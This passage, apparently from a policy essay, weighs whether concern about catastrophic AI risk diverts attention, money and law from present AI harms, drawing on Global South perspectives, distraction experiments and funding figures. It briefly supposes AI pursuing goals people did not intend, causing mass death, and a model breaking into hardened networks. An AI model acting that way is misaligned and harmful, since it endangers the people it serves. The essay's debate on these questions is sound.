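| A chatbot recommends dangerous doses in Khmer | A matter for health regulators | AI safety | Health experts investigate with the developer's help |
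| A model can break into hardened networks | AI safety | AI safety, competing with the other cases for money | Frontier testers investigate and warn hospitals and councils |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want closer integration than this. They argue that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places. This might help people notice common causes, but an equality lawyer and a hacking specialist can use the same incident database without being on the same team.

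### A narrow focus from the Global South

The dispute doesn't simply divide rich countries from poor ones. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that these countries need to be concerned about highly capable AI specifically, as well as AI in general. They define it as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They identify six dangers for the Global South: a harsher economy, more damaging wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures, and mass death if AI pursues goals that people did not intend.

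Each danger would make an existing weakness worse. Many of these countries, for example, earn money from cheap labour, including telephone and computer services for foreign companies. If AI can do that work, the companies may automate it at home. Dictators might prefer AI to human police, who are more likely to refuse an order out of conscience. A government acting alone could do little about such systems, since people can get round a national ban on an online service. Abungu and colleagues therefore want expert groups that specifically study highly capable AI, and coalitions of countries that press the leading companies while they are still developing it.

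Most of the paper consists of forecasts, so it is more useful as a list of things to prepare for than as evidence of how likely they are. It combines the narrow and broad views by concentrating on the most capable models but including unemployment and cultural loss among the harms to fear. Abungu had already written about catastrophic risk a year earlier, in Abungu, Malonza and Adan's *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), which considers what part Global South countries could play in governing it.

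The focus on catastrophe has critics in rich countries as well. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports this warning and questions why existential risk should rank first. But it also argues that a focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe what AI could do to the Global South.

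### Does fear of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is doing now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were and how serious they would be.

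The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

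This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once. People can also rate two problems highly without giving anything up, whereas a minister with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Karanam draws on in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggests that existential risk is not their main worry either.

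Public opinion may have little influence on budgets in any case. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that people broadly favour strong rules for AI but rank AI low among public issues, and that elites and institutions largely determine policy on such issues. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but adds that they do not settle what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

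### Does it take their money and staff?

Müller and Spielkamp argue that work on long-term risk receives "outsized resources", citing the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, had directed to AI safety research. That figure comes from a 2023 LessWrong overview, and they give no comparable total for work on present harms, so it can't show how unequal the funding is. The British figures allow a better comparison. The main programme on bias had offered less than a hundredth of what the government's AI institute got for a single year.

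Even a large imbalance in spending doesn't prove that one kind of work took money from the other. Suppose a ministry spends £10 million a year on auditing AI systems for discrimination, then adds £50 million for work on frontier models. The auditors' share falls from 100 per cent to 17 per cent, but they still have £10 million. If the ministry had instead cut their budget to £5 million to pay for part of the new work, frontier models would have taken money from them. Only yearly spending figures for both kinds of work could distinguish the two cases, and supporters of the distraction argument have not produced them.

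*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar gaps in the common criticism that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. The paper concedes that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms, but the cause might then be the companies' influence rather than the fear of extinction.

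The changes to the British and American institutes' names and remits are closer to direct evidence, since Britain explicitly excluded bias. But neither government gave extinction risk as its main reason for the changes.

Some supporters of the narrow view think catastrophic risk is the neglected subject. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers worldwide have never had a serious conversation about it. This is one author's guess, but if it is roughly right, those policymakers can't have spent much time on the subject.

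Both kinds of work may lose more to economic ambitions and lobbying than to each other. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. The US government nevertheless removed barriers for industry, Britain's AI bill stalled, and the EU delayed parts of its law. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people, and that the movement needs a coalition with broader appeal. ControlAI's support from 112 lawmakers suggests that a narrow message can still work well with politicians, so campaigners may need different messages for different audiences.

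### Do other laws cover present harms?

The narrow view partly depends on somebody else dealing with everyday harms. In rich countries the necessary laws mostly exist. A council that treats migrants unfairly may break equality law whatever software it uses, and theft laws still apply to a thief who clones a voice. But enforcement is often poor, as it was with New York's hiring-audit law, and people can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

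The gaps are larger in much of the Global South. Abungu and colleagues report that many countries there still lack data protection laws or struggle to apply them, and that corruption and political pressure affect many courts. They knew of no regulator in these countries that had investigated how its society used AI. That was probably too broad, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, though a single order does not amount to regular supervision.

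New laws may not fill the gaps soon. Okolo and Raji examine a Nigerian bill that passed its second reading in December 2024 along with three others. The bill would prohibit discrimination and require risk assessments, but it doesn't sort systems by how dangerous they are, and it lacks detailed technical requirements. Critics of a 2023 Kenyan bill say it has no effective means of enforcement. If AI safety institutes in such countries left everyday harms to other bodies, perhaps nobody would deal with them.

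Existing law is also a flawed guide to what counts as AI safety. Hacking and biological attacks are already crimes in most countries, yet supporters of the narrow view rightly want tests for both, because a prosecution would come too late. A court order can also come too late for a tenant who has already lost her home. A better question is whether the law can prevent a particular harm or repair it afterwards. A court can order a council to repay money, but it can't reverse a pandemic, which is a good reason to give the worst dangers special attention. To judge how well the law covers everything else, researchers would need to know how many people harmed by AI systems get a decision reversed or receive compensation, but good comparative figures are lacking.

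### Do fixes for one kind of harm help with the other?

Some harms have a common cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a developer could reduce both by filtering that text better. Similarly, weak safeguards in neglected languages endanger local users and help attackers anywhere, and strengthening them would reduce both problems.

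Other fixes don't carry over. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does nothing for the council's screening tool, which can't write text. A fix for one harm can also make another worse. Abungu and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than the earlier GPT-3. The study attributed this to training on human ratings, a method that developers also use to make models safer. If the raters mostly share Western values, the model may become less likely to help with a crime but also less respectful of a religious user's culture. The two models probably differed in other ways, so the ratings may not explain the whole change.

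People also disagree about whether today's fixes will work on much more capable models. Kasirzadeh compares AI with aviation, where early inspections developed into strict rules over decades as people learned from failures. The comparison is reasonable for most harms, because a regulator can learn from one bad hiring tool and improve the next. It fails for a disaster that nobody survives, and it is weak if models improve faster than regulators can learn. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that it is an assumption that present and future systems are similar, and that this is more plausible in some cases than in others.

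Work on present harms might also reduce the risk of catastrophe indirectly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Müller and Spielkamp suggest one way this could happen: human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and so cannot deal with a threat to everyone. This is plausible, but neither paper measures how likely it is, and the 2022 paper is presented as only a first step.

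Direct experiments would give better evidence on whether technical fixes carry over. Researchers could train an open-weight model to refuse Khmer-language requests for help with weapons, then test whether its medical advice in Khmer also became safer and whether it started refusing harmless questions.
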